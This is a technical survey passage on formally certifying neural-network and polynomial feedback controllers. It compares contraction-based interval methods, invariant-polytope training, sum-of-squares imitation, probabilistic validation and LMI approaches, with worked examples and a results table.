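A contracting closed loop brings any two trajectories closer together at an exponential rate, not just each trajectory closer to one equilibrium. This makes it useful for following a moving reference, such as a flight path. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train a controller together with a network that defines the distance. The distance depends on a positive definite matrix M(x) that varies with the state, and contraction at rate c requires

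MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM ⪯ 0

at every state in the region, where J is the matrix of slopes of the closed loop and Ṁ is the rate of change of M along the motion. This is a matrix inequality at each state, so there are infinitely many of them.

Contraction with a constant matrix M is stricter than stability. For ẋ = 0.2x − 0.8 tanh(x), a continuous-time version of the running example, every state within ±4.00 returns to zero, but the slope is negative only for |x| < 1.32. Outside that range, neighbouring trajectories separate for a while before they converge. A matrix M that changes with the state can compensate for this, which is the reason to learn M.

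The method computes an interval for each entry of the matrix over a whole box of states, rather than testing states one at a time. It must then show that no matrix within these intervals violates the condition. With 10 state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, and checking every combination of their end points would take more than 10³⁰ eigenvalue calculations. A theorem about interval matrices reduces this to 2ⁿ calculations for n state variables, or 1,024 here.

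How the condition is written also affects the result, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a separate unknown. Harapanahalli and colleagues rewrite the condition so that variables appear fewer times. In their one-state example, the usual form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5 and fails, while the rewritten form gives −5 to 0 and passes.

They tested the method on a quadrotor with 10 states and a controller with two layers of 32 neurons. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer and certified contraction over a region 20 metres wide in each direction, with roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees. The proof doesn't guarantee that every trajectory starting in this region converges, because a trajectory could leave it. Some simulated trajectories left the region and then returned.

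The guarantee holds only if the drone starts close enough to its reference. With the limits that Harapanahalli and colleagues place on M, their simple bound for a drone hovering level allows a starting distance of about 0.056, or roughly 6 centimetres of position error or 3 degrees of tilt. The true distance may be larger because the bound is a worst case. They do not account for limits on the control inputs or prove that the state stays in the region, and they leave both to future work.

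### More than 50 states

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, prove a weaker property but handle systems with far more states. They certify that the state never leaves a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. To do this, they only need to show that the motion on each face doesn't point outwards.

A plain box often can't have this property. Take a cart with position x₁ and velocity x₂, where the force sets the rate of change of the velocity. At the corner (1, 1) of the box from −1 to 1, the position is increasing whatever the force, so the state leaves. Adding the faces x₁ + x₂ = ±1 cuts off that corner. With the force −2x₁ − 3x₂, no face then lets the state out:

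- On x₁ = 1, the velocity is at most 0, so the position doesn't increase.
- On x₂ = 1, the position is between −1 and 0, so the force is at most −1.
- On x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2.

The condition on the opposite faces follows by symmetry. Each face needs only one guaranteed bound, so the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of faces instead of exponentially with the number of states. The training loss includes the condition as a penalty on bounds with the wrong sign.

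The largest test is a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 states in total. The vehicles share one control network with three layers of 32 neurons, and the polytope has 168 faces. Setup and training took about 25 minutes, and the proof covers errors of up to 10% in every vehicle's acceleration. The system is easier than its size suggests, because the vehicles are identical, have two states each, and react to only a few others. The polytope is also fixed in advance and small, with positions and velocities at most 0.1 to 0.9 from their targets.

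In a second test, the method of Harapanahalli and Coogan trains a network to imitate an LQR controller for a segway with three states, whose 11 physical parameters can each be off by 2%. This took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 for *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022), which checks samples on the boundary of a Lyapunov level set after training. The polytope's volume was about 100 times smaller than that of the region from *FI-ODE*, because Harapanahalli and Coogan's method can't adjust the polytope's shape during training.

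### Plant, size, region and time

The table lists the largest system for which each method gave a formal proof of the stated property. Times include training.

| Method | Plant | Size | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | known, nonlinear | 8 states, 16 neurons | convergence, volume 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.0 hours |
| Shi and colleagues | known, nonlinear | 8 states, 16 neurons | convergence, volume 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 hours |
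| Li and colleagues | known, nonlinear | 4 states | convergence to a small set, volume 306 | 23 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | known, nonlinear | 10 states, 64 neurons | contraction while inside a box | 11 minutes |
| Harapanahalli and Coogan | nonlinear, bounded disturbances | 56 states, 96 neurons | state stays in a polytope | 25 minutes |

The volumes can't be compared between rows because they have different dimensions and units. Even the largest ellipsoid that fits in an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6% of it. The controllers are about as small as those in the semidefinite experiments, so none of these results shows that a large network can be certified.

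Of these controllers, only the segway network imitates an expert. The training minimises a sum of losses by gradient descent, so one could add a behaviour-cloning loss, but these experiments don't show how much that would shrink the certified region.

### Imitating with polynomials

If the policy is a polynomial instead of a network, semidefinite constraints can still be used, and sectors are not needed. East uses the controller u = K(x)Z(x), where Z is a vector of monomials in the states, such as x₁ and x₁x₂, and K is a matrix of polynomials. The change of variables for linear gains still works, with F(x) = K(x)P(x) in place of L = KQ. The stability condition becomes a matrix of polynomials that must be negative definite at every state, which a sum-of-squares program can establish.

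One of East's test problems is an undamped oscillator, ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + u, with the expert u = −0.1(x₁ + x₁³ + x₂ + x₂³). Its stability follows from the fourth-degree function

V = 0.55x₁² + 0.025x₁⁴ + 0.5x₂²

whose rate of change is −0.1(x₂² + x₂⁴), minus a sum of squares. This is zero only when x₂ = 0, and the state can't stay there unless x₁ is zero too. The proof covers every starting state, but it assumes an unlimited actuator, since at x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0 the expert applies an input of −101.

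The programs also grow quickly with the number of states. A system with 4 states has 35 products of up to three state variables, and one with 12 states has 455. East's examples have two states.

*Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems Through Imitation* (Abyaneh and Lin, 2023) applies the idea to robot motion. It uses demonstrations to jointly fit a policy that maps position to velocity and a polynomial Lyapunov function for each coordinate. The policy has degree 12 and the Lyapunov functions have degree 4. The problem isn't convex because the policy and the Lyapunov functions are multiplied together, and the solver works iteratively from an initial guess.

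On handwriting motions, the learned policy reached the target from everywhere in the plotted area, while some paths of a network trained by adversarial imitation did not. The policy could also learn a motion from a single demonstration. Abyaneh and Lin ran it on a robot arm, where it reproduced tasks such as picking up and placing an object. The guarantee covers the planned motion, and it applies to the arm only as far as the arm's own controller follows the commanded velocities.

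### Imitating without a proof

Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, train a neural-network controller but do not prove that it is stable. Their expert combines a nonlinear controller, which may be slow, with an observer that estimates the state from measurements. They train a recurrent model to reproduce the inputs and outputs of the loop that this expert controls. During training, they also fit a candidate Lyapunov function to the estimated states, which pushes the model towards input-to-state practical stability. This means that the state ends up near the target, within a distance that depends on the disturbances and a fixed margin.

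Xie and colleagues test their method on a continuous stirred-tank chemical reactor, using probabilistic validation after training to assess practical stability and whether the reactor stays within its limits. The imitation controller with a learned Lyapunov function did better than one trained on imitation alone.

Probabilistic validation simulates randomly drawn scenarios and uses the results to bound the probability of failure. In its simplest form, if the true failure rate is ε, the probability that N independent scenarios all succeed is (1 − ε)ᴺ. If 1,375 scenarios all succeed, the failure rate is therefore below 1% with 99.9999% confidence. The number of states doesn't appear in this formula, so the method also works for plants that no verifier can handle. By the same formula, the million converging trajectories of Li and colleagues imply a failure rate below about 3 in a million for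 their twelve-state quadrotor, with 95% confidence.

However, the statement holds only for scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the tests, and only for the simulated duration. It gives no guarantee for a particular starting state. An unverified learned Lyapunov function can improve the controller, but it doesn't remove these limits.

### When the semidefinite route is preferable

For a strongly nonlinear plant with known equations and a few states, branch and bound now certifies much larger regions than a single LMI built from sector bounds. The semidefinite approach works better when the plant is close to linear and the uncertainty has a known structure.

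Branch and bound can treat an uncertain parameter, such as δ in the plant x⁺ = (1.2 + δ)x + u, as an extra dimension of each box, and interval methods covered 11 uncertain parameters in the segway test. But unmodelled dynamics, such as those of the steering actuator in Yin and colleagues' vehicle analysis, have their own internal state, so no finite-dimensional box can cover every possibility. An integral quadratic constraint covers them all, so a single LMI certifies the network for infinitely many plants, including ones with more states than the model.

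The LMI also has an advantage when the network is small. With 20 states and 20 neurons, the LMI for a trained controller has 230 unknowns, while halving a box once along each of 20 dimensions gives about a million boxes. The LMI also proves convergence to the equilibrium itself, without excluding a neighbourhood around it.

Heat-like processes are an extreme case, because their state is a whole temperature profile. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) splits the profile into infinitely many wave patterns, of which only a finite number can decay too slowly or grow. A matrix inequality covers those patterns together with the network. Each remaining pattern must satisfy a scalar condition, which is easier to meet the faster the pattern decays, so it is enough to check the slowest one. The later *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for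 Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* keeps this split.
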